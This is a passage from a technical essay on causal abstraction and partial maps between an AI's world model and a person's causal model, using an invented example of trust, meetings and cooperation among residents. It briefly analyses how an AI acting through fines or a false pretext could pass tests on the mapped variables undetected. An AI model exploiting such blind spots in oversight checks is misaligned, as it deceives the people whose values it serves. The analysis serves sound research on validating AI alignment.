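Consistent removals can be applied one after another, so the two theorems together cover a large model with many unmapped variables. One can ignore the unmapped variables downstream of the mapped ones, skip those between them, and treat those upstream as noise.

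### Models with feedback

Many people's models of the world probably contain loops. For example, residents' trust in each other may lead them to cooperate, which in turn builds trust. *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) studies when one can marginalize such models.

Their condition is that the equations of the removed variables have exactly one solution for every combination of values of the remaining variables and, apart from cases of probability zero, of the outside influences. The removed part then behaves like a black box with one output for each input, and one can substitute that output into the other equations. If a model has no loops, the condition always holds, because one can compute the removed variables one after another, from causes to effects. Loops don't necessarily break it. In a variation on the residents' example,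 suppose trust T and cooperation C are quantities with the equations

T = 0.5C + u and C = 0.5T + v,

where u and v are outside influences. Given C, there is exactly one value of T, so we can remove T. This gives C = 0.25C + 0.5u + v. Cooperation now appears on both sides, but the equation still has a single solution, C = (2u + 4v)/3.

Other loops do cause trouble. Bongers and colleagues give an example with three variables:

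- V₁ = 1 if V₂ = V₃, and V₁ = V₁ + 1 otherwise;
- V₂ = V₂;
- V₃ is a random outside influence.

The equation for V₂ allows any value, so we have no unique value to substitute and can't remove V₂ alone. We can remove V₁ and V₂ together, because each value of V₃ gives exactly one solution for the pair. The equation V₁ = V₁ + 1 has no solution, so V₂ must equal V₃, and then V₁ must be 1. If a partial map covered V₁ but not V₂, this procedure could remove the unmapped V₂ only by also removing the mapped V₁.

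The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In this case, one can find a model of V₁ and V₃ by inspection. The model V₁ = 1, with V₃ random as before, gives the right answer for every intervention on those two variables. But sometimes no reduced model exists. In another example from the paper, the equation for V₂ amounts to V₂² = V₁², and V₃ copies V₂, so setting V₁ to 3 leaves V₃ at either 3 or −3. No equation for V₃ in terms of V₁ can reproduce this, because an equation in a structural causal model gives only one value.

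When the condition does hold, intervening on the remaining variables and then marginalizing gives the same model as marginalizing and then intervening, so the reduced model gives the same results as the original for every intervention on those variables. Bongers and colleagues prove that this is also true for counterfactuals, or what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. *Causal Graphs, Markov Properties and Do-calculus for Stochastic Differential Equations* (2026) extends the result about interventions to models in which variables change continuously under random disturbances.

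### Removing trust from the residents' model

Written out in full, the invented example has three independent random numbers, U_W, U_X and U_Y, each uniform between 0 and 1:

- W = 1 if U_W < 0.5;
- X = 1 if U_X < 0.2 + 0.6W;
- Y = 1 if U_Y < 0.1 + 0.3X + 0.5W.

Each variable is 0 otherwise. We can delete D straight away because it has no effects. To remove W, we replace it in the other two equations with [U_W < 0.5], which stands for 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not:

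- X = 1 if U_X < 0.2 + 0.6[U_W < 0.5];
- Y = 1 if U_Y < 0.1 + 0.3X + 0.5[U_W < 0.5].

U_W now appears in both equations. The graph has an arrow from X to Y because the meeting makes cooperation more likely, and a two-headed arrow between X and Y because both depend on the random number U_W.

Setting X replaces its equation and leaves U_W alone, so half the buildings still have U_W below 0.5. The probability of cooperation is then

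- P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65;
- P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35.

Observing X is different because a meeting is evidence of trust. Of the buildings that hold a meeting, 80% have U_W below 0.5, compared with 20% of those that don't. So

- P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80;
- P(Y = 1 | X = 0) = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20.

Calling a meeting raises the probability of cooperation by 0.30, but a comparison of buildings with and without meetings would suggest 0.60.

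Two shortcuts each get half of these numbers wrong. The first fits a model to what people observe, with an arrow from X to Y and unrelated outside influences. The second substitutes W's equation into those for X and Y but draws a separate random number for each.

| Reduced model | Observing X = 1 | Observing X = 0 | Setting X = 1 | Setting X = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared random number | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
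| Fitted to observations, nothing shared | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Separate random numbers | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

Only the model with the shared random number matches the person's original model throughout. To fit the observations and also give 0.65 and 0.35 for setting X, a reduced model must record the hidden common cause. *Causal models in string diagrams* (2023) makes the same point about graphs, where keeping only the arrows between the remaining variables loses the causal role of the hidden ones, but latent projection preserves enough of it for many purposes.

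The shared number also matters for counterfactuals. Suppose a building held no meeting and its residents didn't cooperate. A meeting raises the threshold for U_Y by 0.3 at every level of trust, so it would have changed the outcome from non-cooperation to cooperation in 30% of the buildings without one. Since residents don't cooperate in 80% of those buildings, the probability that a meeting would have led these residents to cooperate is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The model fitted to observations gives 0.75, twice as much.

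These figures depend on the person's equations, and data about meetings and cooperation alone would not give them. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) restates the known result that one can calculate an effect from observations in the original graph exactly when one can in the projected graph, and by the same formula. No such formula exists here. The 40% of buildings that had a meeting and cooperated would also cooperate if X were set to 1. Of the 50% without a meeting, anywhere from none to all might cooperate if they had one. Observations of X and Y alone therefore place P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) anywhere between 0.4 and 0.9. By the same reasoning, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) lies between 0.1 and 0.6, so the effect of a meeting could be anything from −0.2 to 0.8.

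The reduced model still depends on the person's beliefs about trust, even though it no longer includes trust as a variable. If those beliefs are wrong, the 0.65 may be wrong too, and nobody could discover this just by watching which buildings hold meetings and which cooperate. Experiments with meetings could reveal it, and so could an AI's model that predicts the effects of meetings well.

### What the reduced model cannot answer

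The most obvious loss is that we can no longer ask about acting on trust. In the original model, setting W to 1 makes a meeting likely and cooperation likelier still:

- P(Y = 1 | do(W = 1)) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84;
- P(Y = 1 | do(W = 0)) = 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.16.

The difference is 0.68, more than twice the effect of a meeting. Someone who wanted cooperation and had the full model would look for ways to build trust. An AI that planned with the reduced model would never consider this, because no intervention in that model corresponds to building trust. The reduced model still contains the random number U_W, but interventions can only set variables, not outside influences such as U_W.

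The reduced model also no longer shows what the hidden common cause was. If W had stood for good weather, with the same probabilities, removing it would have produced the same equations for X and Y. This loss doesn't affect predictions of cooperation after an invitation, but it matters to a person who values trust.

Combining equations to remove a variable can hide a mechanism completely. In an example from Bongers and colleagues, one variable copies another, and a third equals the original minus the copy. The original influences the third variable both directly and through the copy, and the two influences cancel exactly. Removing the copy leaves an equation that sets the third variable to 0, so neither influence appears in the reduced model. If somebody held the copy fixed, the third variable would follow the original, which the reduced model could not predict. Latent projection would still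 draw an arrow from the original to the third variable, since it uses only the graph and not the equations. An arrow in a projected graph therefore indicates a possible influence, not necessarily an actual one.

### Consolidating equations instead

Willig and colleagues object to marginalization because it removes a variable together with all the interventions on it. They propose consolidation, which also stops computing the unwanted variables but keeps the effects of acting on them. The combined equation takes the list of current interventions as an additional input. In effect, each variable V that somebody might set gets an equation with two branches:

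V = c if do(V = c) is on the list; otherwise V follows its usual equation.

One then combines and simplifies these equations until only the variables of interest remain. By definition, the consolidated model must give those variables the same distribution as the original model under every allowed intervention. If no interventions on the removed variables are allowed, consolidation reduces to marginalization.

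The paper's simplest example is a row of dominoes in which each domino falls if the previous one does. Marginalizing the middle dominoes leaves the rule that the last domino falls if the first one does, which is wrong if somebody holds up a domino in between. The consolidated rule allows for at most one intervention. If somebody acts on a domino, the last domino does the same as that one, and otherwise it does the same as the first. This short rule works for a row of any length.

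Another example concerns a milling machine whose cutter loses 15% of its sharpness per day at average use, while workers sometimes grind it back to full sharpness. The original model has a sharpness variable for each day. The consolidated equation is

sharpness on day t = 0.85^(t − t₀),

where t₀ is the day of the last grinding, or 0 if there has been none. If the workers grind the cutter on days 12 and 24, its sharpness on day 30 is 0.85⁶, or about 0.38. A marginalized model that ignores the grinding predicts 0.85³⁰, which is less than 0.01.

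Consolidating the residents' model gives the same equations for X and Y as before, except that if somebody has set W, the chosen value replaces the bracket [U_W < 0.5]. The consolidated model still contains only X and Y as variables, but it gives 0.84 for do(W = 1) and 0.16 for do(W = 0), as the original does.

Consolidation replaces part of the causal graph with what Willig and colleagues call a black box, and the combined equation isn't always simpler than the ones it replaces. Every variable that somebody might act on adds a branch, and the branches may not simplify as well as they do in the domino example. The definition also requires an exact match, though the researchers suggest allowing a small error. Consolidation differs less from marginalization than their title suggests. Marginalization already preserves every intervention on the variables that remain, so consolidation adds only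 the ability to model interventions on the removed ones.

The consolidated model also needs as input when somebody has set W and to what value, which is harder to supply with a partial map. In the milling example, the workers can supply it because they know when they have ground the cutter. An AI that fines the residents has no such record for trust, which is W in that example, because trust is unmapped. Consolidation preserves the person's beliefs about what would follow from a change in trust, but using them requires some other way to find out which of the AI's actions change it.

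## Testing the map on the variables it covers

A partial map can be wrong even about the variables it covers. Under a good map, the AI's model of the residents and the human's model would predict the same effect of the meeting (X) on cooperation (Y). The usual definitions of a good map don't apply to a partial map, because they require a counterpart for every variable in the human's model.

### Only the AI's model may have unused variables

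Constructive abstraction, a widely used standard, gives every human variable a separate group of the AI's variables. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) compute each human variable's value from the state of its group and put the AI's variables with no counterpart in the human's model into a leftover group. The human's model is a constructive abstraction of the AI's if the resulting map is interventionally consistent.

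The leftover group can be empty or contain almost everything, but every human variable needs a nonempty group, and each value of the variable must correspond to some state of that group. Trust (W) and respectful treatment (D) have no groups, so the person's model cannot be a constructive abstraction of the AI's, however closely the two models match on meetings and cooperation.

Proposition 40 in the same paper breaks any such map into three operations. Marginalization removes the leftover variables, a variable merge turns each remaining group into a single variable, and a value merge treats several values of a variable as one. The paper's example is a small network that computes the larger of two positive numbers. In simpler notation, the inputs are a and b, and the network computes

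- p = a − b if that is positive, and 0 otherwise;
- q = b − a if that is positive, and 0 otherwise;
- r = a + b;
- m = (p + q + r)/2.

The sum p + q is the distance between the inputs, so m is the larger input. For a = 5 and b = 3, m = (2 + 0 + 8)/2 = 5.

| Operation | Inner variables afterwards | Equation for m |
|---|---|---|
| None | p, q and r | (p + q + r)/2 |
| Marginalize r | p and q | (p + q + a + b)/2 |
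| Merge p and q into s | s, a pair of numbers | (p + q + a + b)/2, with p and q read from s |
| Merge the values of s | s = 1 if p > 0, and 0 otherwise | a if s = 1; b if s = 0 |

The last row describes the task as a person might: check whether the first number is larger, then output the larger one. It gives the correct answer for every pair of inputs but fails if somebody intervenes on s. Suppose a = 3 and b = 5, and someone sets p to 2 and q to 0, the values they would have if the inputs were swapped. The original network then gives m = (2 + 0 + 8)/2 = 5, while the final model has s = 1 and gives m = 3. Geiger and colleagues present the final model as a constructive abstraction of the network, but this is true only if the agreed set of interventions excludes those on s. The value merge causes this failure by discarding the size of the difference, which m still depends on.

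A map is "onto" if it reaches everything in its target. Zennaro (2022), in *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models*, reviews which definitions of abstraction require the map to be onto and what dropping that requirement would allow. In one example, the map links smoking and lung cancer in a fine model to the same two variables in a coarse one. The coarse model also contains environmental factors that influence both, but no variable in the fine model corresponds to them. Among the residents, trust is in the same position as these environmental factors. Zennaro suggests that such a variable may be part of the fine model's outside influences, which the coarse model makes explicit.

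The requirement that maps be onto remains common. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) unifies several definitions in one framework and keeps the requirement. Deleting it would not be enough, because interventional consistency compares the probabilities of complete states of the human's model, and a partial map never yields a complete state.

### Marginalizing first, or embedding

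One repair is to marginalize W and D out of the human's model, as in the previous section, and then test whether the reduced model of X and Y is an ordinary constructive abstraction of the AI's model. Both remaining variables have groups, so the existing definitions and theorems apply unchanged.

The alternative is to keep the human's model whole and compare only part of it with the AI's. Otsuka and Saigo (2022), in *On the Equivalence of Causal Models*, relate models with different causal graphs through a map that preserves the direction of the arrows. They show that interventions in one model can still translate consistently into the other, even if the coarse graph contains extra variables that nothing maps to. But Zennaro points out that their definition requires every variable of the fine model to map to something. It therefore allows unmapped variables only in the coarse model, which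 makes it a poor fit for an AI that tracks thousands of variables for which the person has no concept. Lorenz and Tull consider the definition better suited to equivalent models than to genuine abstraction.

Schooltink and Zennaro's causal embeddings map a selection of the AI's variables onto a selection of the human's, so both models can have unused variables. An embedding must also respect the causal graphs, a condition that takes two definitions to state.

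- A *mediated adjacency* from one selected variable to another is a chain of arrows between them on which every intermediate variable is unselected. A single arrow also counts.
- A *mediated confounder* of two selected variables is an unselected common cause that reaches each of them by such a chain. It can be an explicit variable or an outside influence.

Two human variables must have a mediated adjacency exactly when some variable in the first one's group has a mediated adjacency to some variable in the second one's group. The same rule applies to mediated confounders.

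In the person's model, meetings have an arrow to cooperation, and trust is a mediated confounder of the two. An embedding therefore requires the AI's model to contain a common cause of meetings and cooperation that the map does not use. This cause need not resemble trust and could be hundreds of variables about who talks to whom. Without such a cause, the correlation between meetings and cooperation would have different causes in the two models.

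These conditions otherwise allow the human's model to differ from the AI's. It may have two chains of arrows where the AI's has one, or an explicit common cause where the AI's has only an outside influence. It may even have an extra variable in the middle of what is a single arrow in the AI's model. Schooltink and Zennaro admit that this last difference can be unintuitive, and suggest that anyone who wants to exclude it add a condition like Otsuka and Saigo's.

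### The size of the mismatch

The graph conditions concern which effects exist, not how large they are. To measure the rest, let S and T be sets of mapped human variables, and let s be a setting of the AI's variables in the groups for S. The *embedding error* is the largest value, over all choices of S, T and s, of

D( P(T | do(S = τ(s))), P(τ(T) | do(s)) ).

The first distribution comes from the human's model and the second from the AI's model, where τ(T) denotes the values the map gives for T. D can be any measure of the distance between two distributions. A simple choice is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. For a variable that is 0 or 1, this is the difference between the two probabilities that it equals 1.

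In the invented example, the person's model gives P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.65, and the AI's model gives the same value if the meeting is held by invitation. Fines lower the probability of trust to 0.1, so the AI's model then gives 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.45.

| Route to the meeting | Cooperation in the AI's model | Cooperation in the person's model | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |
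| Fines | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| False pretext | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |

The false pretext passes perfectly. It changes only D, so no test on the mapped variables could detect the deception.

The measured error depends on whether the test includes the fines. If the meeting's group includes the AI's variables for how the residents were summoned, one setting of that group is a meeting under threat of fines, and the error is 0.20. If those variables are in the leftover group, the formula never sets them, and the same map has an error of 0. The fines also raise the question of what "set X to 1" should mean when the routes disagree, which the next section discusses.

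A low error can also come from mapping very little. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2022), in *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models*, note that a search for the coarse model with the smallest error may collapse every variable into one variable that has a single value. The two models' predictions then always match, so the error is zero. They propose adding a penalty for lost information. In their toy model of environmental stress, smoking and cancer, leaving out the stress variable does not increase the consistency error but gives an information loss of about 0.44.

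Partial maps have a similar weakness, because dropping a variable from the map removes comparisons from the maximum, which can lower the error but not raise it. A map that covered only the meeting would score zero even with fines. The penalty that Zennaro and colleagues propose would not fully address this, because it measures how much of the fine model's distribution one can reconstruct from the coarse one. Someone transferring values would want to know which human variables are missing and how much the person cares about them.

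### What a perfect score leaves open

Schooltink and Zennaro prove three theorems about how the graph conditions relate to the error. Theorem 2 concerns only the graphs. If the human's graph implies something about the effects of interventions on the mapped variables, such as that setting one cannot affect another, then the AI's graph implies it too.

Theorem 3 shows that if a map between variables satisfies the graph conditions, then some choice of equations for the human's model, together with suitable functions for the values, makes the error zero. The proof constructs these equations. Unmapped variables that influence mapped ones pass on everything they receive from their causes, and the other unmapped variables can have any equations. This guarantee is weak for transferring values because the person already has equations, and these may give a nonzero error even when the map satisfies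 the graph conditions.

According to Theorem 4, a map can have zero error without being an embedding. In the proof, the fine model adds a number that is 0, 2 or 4 to a number that is 0 or 1. The coarse model records only whether the sum is odd. The first number is always even, so setting it never changes the coarse result, and the coarse graph correctly has no arrow from it. The fine graph has one because the first number affects the exact sum. This mismatch between the graphs seems harmless if we only want correct predictions from the human's model, so the graph conditions may be stricter than value transfer needs.

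Marginalizing first and embedding accept exactly the same maps if we require zero error and treat the graph conditions the same way in both approaches. Schooltink and Zennaro's main definition of an embedding projects both graphs onto the selected variables and then requires the human's projected graph to be the grouped version of the AI's. The embedding error also involves only the mapped variables and interventions on them, and a correctly marginalized model preserves all predictions about those variables under those interventions.

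After the test, marginalizing leaves a model of X and Y, whereas an embedding leaves the person's original model, in which trust and respect are still variables that a utility function can refer to. The embedding also keeps the person's beliefs about trust, such as the 0.84 probability of cooperation if somebody sets W to 1, but the test provides only indirect evidence for those beliefs.

To see how indirect, suppose a second person disagrees with the first about trust. This variation is invented too.

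| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a meeting if W = 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Probability of a meeting if W = 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Probability of cooperation | 0.1 + 0.3X + 0.5W | 0.1625 + 0.3X + 0.375W |
| P(Y = 1 \| do(X = 1)) and P(Y = 1 \| do(X = 0)) | 0.65 and 0.35 | 0.65 and 0.35 |
| P(Y = 1 \| X = 1) and P(Y = 1 \| X = 0) | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.80 and 0.20 |
| P(Y = 1 \| do(W = 1)) | 0.84 | 0.81 |
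| P(W = 1 \| X = 1, Y = 1) | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The two people make identical predictions about meetings and cooperation, whether they observe a meeting or call one, so any AI's model that embeds perfectly into one person's model also embeds perfectly into the other's. Yet they disagree about the effect of building trust, and about how likely it is that residents who met and cooperated trust each other. Their disagreement is small in this case, but the test doesn't limit how much people can disagree about D. One person could think that 99% of residents receive respectful treatment and another that 1% do, and both would pass.

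Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. Schooltink and Zennaro note that even when several detailed models embed consistently into the same coarse model, they may not determine all of its distributions. For example, one model of two variables A and B and another of B and C fix the distribution of each pair, but not how C depends on A and B together. Schooltink and Zennaro conjecture that the coarse model is unique if each of its causal and confounding arrows is constrained by at least one embedding. For the residents, that would require a model of how trust leads to meetings, which the AI can't provide while trust is unmapped.

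### When the AI's internal representation changes

Developers update AI systems, and two networks trained on the same data can store the same information in different forms. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* examines whether an abstraction survives such a change when the new representation loses no information. Interventional consistency always survives if we translate the map and the interventions along with the states, but the separate groups might not.

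The paper illustrates this with two variables and the operation XOR ("exclusive or"), which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose the old network stores two numbers, P and Q, each 0 or 1 and each corresponding to a different human variable. The new network keeps Q but replaces P with R = P XOR Q. P can still be recovered as R XOR Q, but this requires both numbers, so the two human variables no longer have separate groups. Intervening is also harder. Setting P to 0 in the old network meant overwriting one number with a constant, but in the new network it means copying the current value of Q into R.

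By the paper's main theorem, a change preserves every constructive abstraction built on the given groups if and only if it recodes each group separately and then, at most, moves the numbers to new positions. The record of which numbers belong to which group must be updated to match. Any other change breaks at least one of these abstractions but may preserve others. Suppose there are four binary numbers in two pairs, and each human variable records whether the numbers in its pair differ. Flipping both numbers of the first pair whenever the third number is 1 mixes the groups, but it preserves this abstraction because it doesn't change whether the first two numbers differ.

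In a small experiment, the researchers trained one reference network and ten others to compress and reconstruct artificial data. Four of the ten reconstructed the data well enough to continue. When the researchers carried changes to a concept in the reference network over to these four, the normalized error was at most 0.012, compared with about 0.007 in the reference network itself. The data and the networks both had a structure that kept the groups apart, so the experiment illustrates the theorem under favourable conditions.

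The theorem covers deterministic models and interventions that set whole groups. It also assumes that every AI variable belongs to some human variable's group, which is not true of a partial map. Mixing between a mapped group and the leftover group may be the greater danger. Suppose P represents the meeting and Q is a leftover number that affects cooperation. After the change to R and Q, the meeting's group has to contain both, so overwriting the group also sets Q. An intervention that once changed only the meeting now also changes a hidden cause of cooperation, as the fines do. It would therefore be unwise to rely on a passed test after an update without repeating it or showing that the groups stayed separate.

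### How far to trust the scores

In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) checked whether more than thirty metrics could tell valid high-level explanations from invalid ones. They used ten systems with accepted high-level explanations, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, a gene network and the MOS 6502 computer chip. For each system, they built the correct map by hand, along with deliberately broken versions.

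Metrics based on causal abstraction were best at separating correct explanations from incorrect ones. Many of the other metrics, which compare outputs, statistical patterns or the information in a system's states, either applied to only a few systems or gave correct explanations poor scores.

In six further experiments, the researchers built faults that were invisible in ordinary observations or appeared only under particular interventions. Interchange intervention accuracy, a causal metric that is the standard score for candidate counterparts in neural networks, detected only two of the six, partly because it checks only the final output and can miss an error in an intermediate variable.

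The researchers' own metric, the Causal Abstraction Error, detected all six faults. It sets several variables at once, measures the disagreement between the two models and averages over many interventions. It also includes what they call a faithfulness test. A map that leaves out some of the AI's variables implies that they don't matter, so the test overwrites them with random values and counts any resulting change in the mapped variables as an error. Without this test, the metric missed two of the six.

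For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect an invalid explanation almost every time. But in an experiment with small transformers that rank numbers, the number needed grew in proportion to the rarity of the inputs on which the explanation was wrong. If one test meeting in a hundred involved fines, it would take about 300 meetings to have a 95% chance of including at least one that did.

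Averaging can also hide a fault in a case that was tested. If the three routes to a meeting are equally common, the average total variation is 0.20/3, or about 0.07. Méloux and colleagues expect a good metric to give a score of at most 0.10 for a valid explanation and at least 0.15 for an invalid one, after rescaling. By that standard, the residents' map would count as valid, even though it overestimates cooperation after a fine by 20 percentage points. The embedding error uses the worst case instead of the average, which is more appropriate if an AI will choose the interventions, since it may choose a rare one.

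The study has limits that matter for partial maps. The researchers acknowledge that their metric evaluates a given map but doesn't prevent someone from constructing an artificial map that passes. All their coarse models are deterministic, and the only transformers were compiled from known programs. Their maps are also onto, so no experiment included a human variable without a counterpart.

With such a variable, a correct partial map can fail the faithfulness test. In the residents example, the AI's leftover variables presumably include whatever makes people trust each other, even if nobody knows how to compute W from them. Overwriting those variables would usually change how often residents cooperate, and the metric would count this as an error. But the person's model implies the same change, since trust affects cooperation there too. The failure alone would therefore not show whether the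 map wrongly omitted something or the test disturbed trust. The leftover variables that caused the failure would still be a good place to look for trust's counterpart.

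## Setting a mapped variable when there are several ways to do it

Suppose two diets raise a person's total cholesterol by the same amount, one by raising low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and the other by raising high-density lipoprotein (HDL). Researchers in causal abstraction often use a simplified account in which LDL makes heart disease more likely and HDL makes it less likely. On that account, raising total cholesterol can make heart disease more or less likely, depending on the diet.

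*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) gives a numerical example. LDL and HDL are each either low (0) or high (1), and total cholesterol is their sum. The probability of heart disease is 0.9 for someone with high LDL and low HDL, and 0.1 for everyone else. Setting the total to 1 by raising LDL gives a probability of 0.9, while setting it to 1 by raising HDL gives 0.1. A coarse model with only the total must give one probability for do(total = 1), so it cannot match both. *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding* (Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2024) attributes conflicting findings about total cholesterol to differences in the proportions of LDL and HDL.

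Acting on a mapped variable raises the same problem, because many states of the AI's model can give the variable the same value but have different consequences. So a mapped variable can lack well-defined interventions.

### The abstract invariance condition

Most definitions of abstraction avoid this problem by assuming the abstract invariance condition, which requires states with the same translation to have the same translated effects. Let a and a′ be two states of the AI's model with τ(a) = τ(a′). Then, for every mapped variable V and every setting u of the outside influences,

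τ_V(f_V(a, u)) = τ_V(f_V(a′, u)).

Here f_V stands for the equations for the AI's variables in V's group, and τ_V is the part of the map that computes V from those variables.

This condition is strict because it applies to each setting of the outside influences separately. If two ways of bringing about a meeting led to cooperation in the same share of buildings but in different buildings, they would violate the condition even though all the probabilities matched. The condition also covers every state of the AI's model, whereas Rubenstein and colleagues require equal effects only among the interventions in an agreed set. Xia and Bareinboim add that the condition is hard to verify because researchers rarely know the true detailed model. Any compression of the data violates the condition if the discarded information affects a later variable.

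In the invented example of the residents, the routes to a meeting (X = 1) disagree about cooperation (Y).

| What happens | Probability of cooperation |
|---|---|
| Nobody intervenes | 0.50 |
| Somebody prevents the meeting | 0.35 |
| An invitation produces the meeting | 0.65 |
| Fines produce the meeting | 0.45 |

The first row averages over buildings that would hold a meeting anyway and buildings that would not. Compared with leaving the residents alone, an invitation makes cooperation more likely and fines make it less likely, so the routes have opposite effects, as the diets do. If fines never create trust, they destroy it in 40% of buildings. In half of those, the residents would cooperate after an invitation but not after a fine, which accounts for the difference of 0.20.

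In the person's full model, a fine both sets X to 1 and lowers the probability of trust (W) to 0.1. If the map covered trust, the AI could translate the fine into this joint intervention, and the person's model would correctly predict 0.45. The person's concept of a meeting is therefore not at fault. The ambiguity in the residents example arises because the map leaves out trust, so the translation of a fine keeps only the part about the meeting. In the cholesterol example, by contrast, the coarse variable itself combines two things with different effects.

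### Permitting only routes that agree

The simplest remedy is to forbid ways of setting the variable that cause disagreement. Rubenstein and colleagues proved that averages of detailed variables can sometimes form a causal model exactly consistent with the detailed one. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (Huang, 2026), which studies data averaged over geographical zones, later gave an exact condition for when setting such an average is well defined.

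Take a zone with n places. Place i has weight wᵢ, such as its population, and its outcome is

Yᵢ = αᵢ + βᵢXᵢ + Uᵢ,

so βᵢ is the effect of X on the outcome in that place. The coarse variables are the weighted averages of X and Y over the zone. Let s = (s₁, …, sₙ) be a change in the places' values of X, and let S be the set of permitted changes, where sums and multiples of permitted changes are also permitted. Setting the average of X is well defined if all permitted ways of reaching the same average of X lead to the same average of Y. By Huang's theorem, this holds if and only if there is a number b such that, for every s in S,

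Σ wᵢβᵢsᵢ = b Σ wᵢsᵢ.

The number b is then the effect of raising the average of X by one unit. This is because two ways of reaching the same average differ by a change with Σ wᵢsᵢ = 0. Such a change must not affect the average outcome, so Σ wᵢβᵢsᵢ must be 0 whenever Σ wᵢsᵢ is. Since both sums are linear in the sᵢ, the first must be a fixed multiple of the second.

If every change is permitted, the condition requires all the βᵢ to be equal. If the only permitted changes are uniform shifts, which change X by the same amount everywhere, the intervention is always well defined and b is the weighted average of the βᵢ. Huang illustrates this with two places of equal weight, where β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 0.

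| How the average of X falls by 1 | Fall in the average of Y |
|---|---|
| X falls by 1 in both places | 1 |
| X falls by 2 in the second place only | 0 |
| X falls by 2 in the first place only | 2 |

Permitting only uniform shifts gives a single answer, 1. But other restrictions also give a single answer. For example, if X must change three times as much in the first place as in the second, the same formula gives 1.5. The effect is well defined when all the permitted ways of changing X give the same answer, but that doesn't show they were the right ones to permit.

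Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, use the term "proportional aggregation" for the case in which no restriction is necessary. Suppose a total A is a weighted sum of components Aⱼ with weights αⱼ, and each component has effect βⱼ on the outcome. If βⱼ = ταⱼ for every j, raising the total by one unit raises the outcome by τ, whichever components change. They note that this is a strong assumption for a total like years of education, because it would mean that an extra year has the same effect on future wages whether a child spends it in kindergarten or in high school.

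In the residents example, the person's own model can help choose the permitted routes. A set containing only fines would be internally consistent, with an effect of 0.45, but the effect in the person's model is 0.65. Permitting invitations and forbidding fines reduces the embedding error, the largest mismatch between the two models' predictions, from 0.20 to 0. This leaves the person's variable and equation unchanged, and it probably fits what most people mean by calling a meeting.

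Unfortunately, the rule also excludes routes that work better than the person expects. Suppose a shared meal would produce the meeting and raise the probability of trust to 0.9. The probability of cooperation would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85. Even if the meal were the best option, the rule would exclude it, just as it excludes the fines, because its effects disagree with the person's model. Still, the restriction seems sensible as a default, because an AI that departs from the person's predictions may also be departing from what the person wanted.

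### Splitting the variable

Instead of forbidding the detailed states, one can give them a value of their own. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) groups detailed states into causal classes, so that all states in a class have the same effects under intervention. The coarse variable records only the class, so setting it leaves many details open, but none that affects the outcome. For instance, fixing when every neuron fires determines whether the brain shows a 30-hertz rhythm, but producing the rhythm doesn't determine the exact firing times.

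In the residents' example, X would have three values: no meeting (with an effect of 0.35), a meeting without fines (0.65) and a meeting under threat of fines (0.45). For cholesterol, splitting the total means going back to LDL and HDL. *From Local to Cluster* (2026) splits as far as possible. It treats a group of detailed variables as a single variable whose value is the full list of their values, so intervening on the group means setting every member at once. This removes the ambiguity completely, because different states of the group never share a value.

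Splitting loses no relevant information about the outcome, and the AI may use any route as long as it reports which one. However, the person's values refer to the original variable. Someone who only wants a meeting to take place can give both kinds of meeting the same utility. But someone who values meetings because they usually express goodwill may never have considered one that residents attend to avoid a fine, and their equation for cooperation has no entry for it. The AI can supply the 0.45 from its own model, but not the person's utility for such a meeting.

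It is also unclear how finely to divide the routes. If each of a thousand possible routes has a slightly different effect on cooperation, exact causal classes give the meeting a thousand values, and the coarse model loses its purpose. One could merge routes whose effects differ by less than some tolerance, which would introduce a small error. The classes also depend on the chosen outcomes. Classes based on cooperation may need to be split further if somebody adds another outcome, such as how many residents move away.

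### Reading the intervention as a mixture

A soft intervention sets a variable to a value drawn from a chosen distribution, whereas an ordinary intervention sets it to one fixed value. Xia and Bareinboim use this idea to define coarse interventions even when the abstract invariance condition fails. Setting the coarse variable to a value then means choosing at random among the detailed states that translate to that value. Their *projected abstractions* use this definition to build a coarse model in three steps.

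1. Divide each detailed variable into a part that the coarse model keeps and a remainder that it discards, such that the two together recover the original value.
2. Make the remainder an outside influence of the coarse model. Its distribution is the frequency of each detailed value, given the coarse value and the variable's causes.
3. Rebuild each equation by recombining the kept part with the remainder, applying the detailed equation and translating the result.

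If xᴸ is a detailed value of X, and xᴴ is the coarse value to which someone sets the variable, the probability of choosing xᴸ is, in simplified notation,

P(X = xᴸ | τ(X) = xᴴ, causes of X).

The procedure resembles marginalization, but it turns only the discarded part of a variable into an outside influence, rather than the whole variable. Xia and Bareinboim prove that the resulting model agrees with the detailed one on observations, interventions and counterfactuals. This is less surprising given that they compare each coarse intervention with the corresponding mixture of ways to carry it out, not with any single way.

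In the main example, two insurers each offer two cheap plans and an expensive one, and the plan determines how likely the insurer is to approve a claim.

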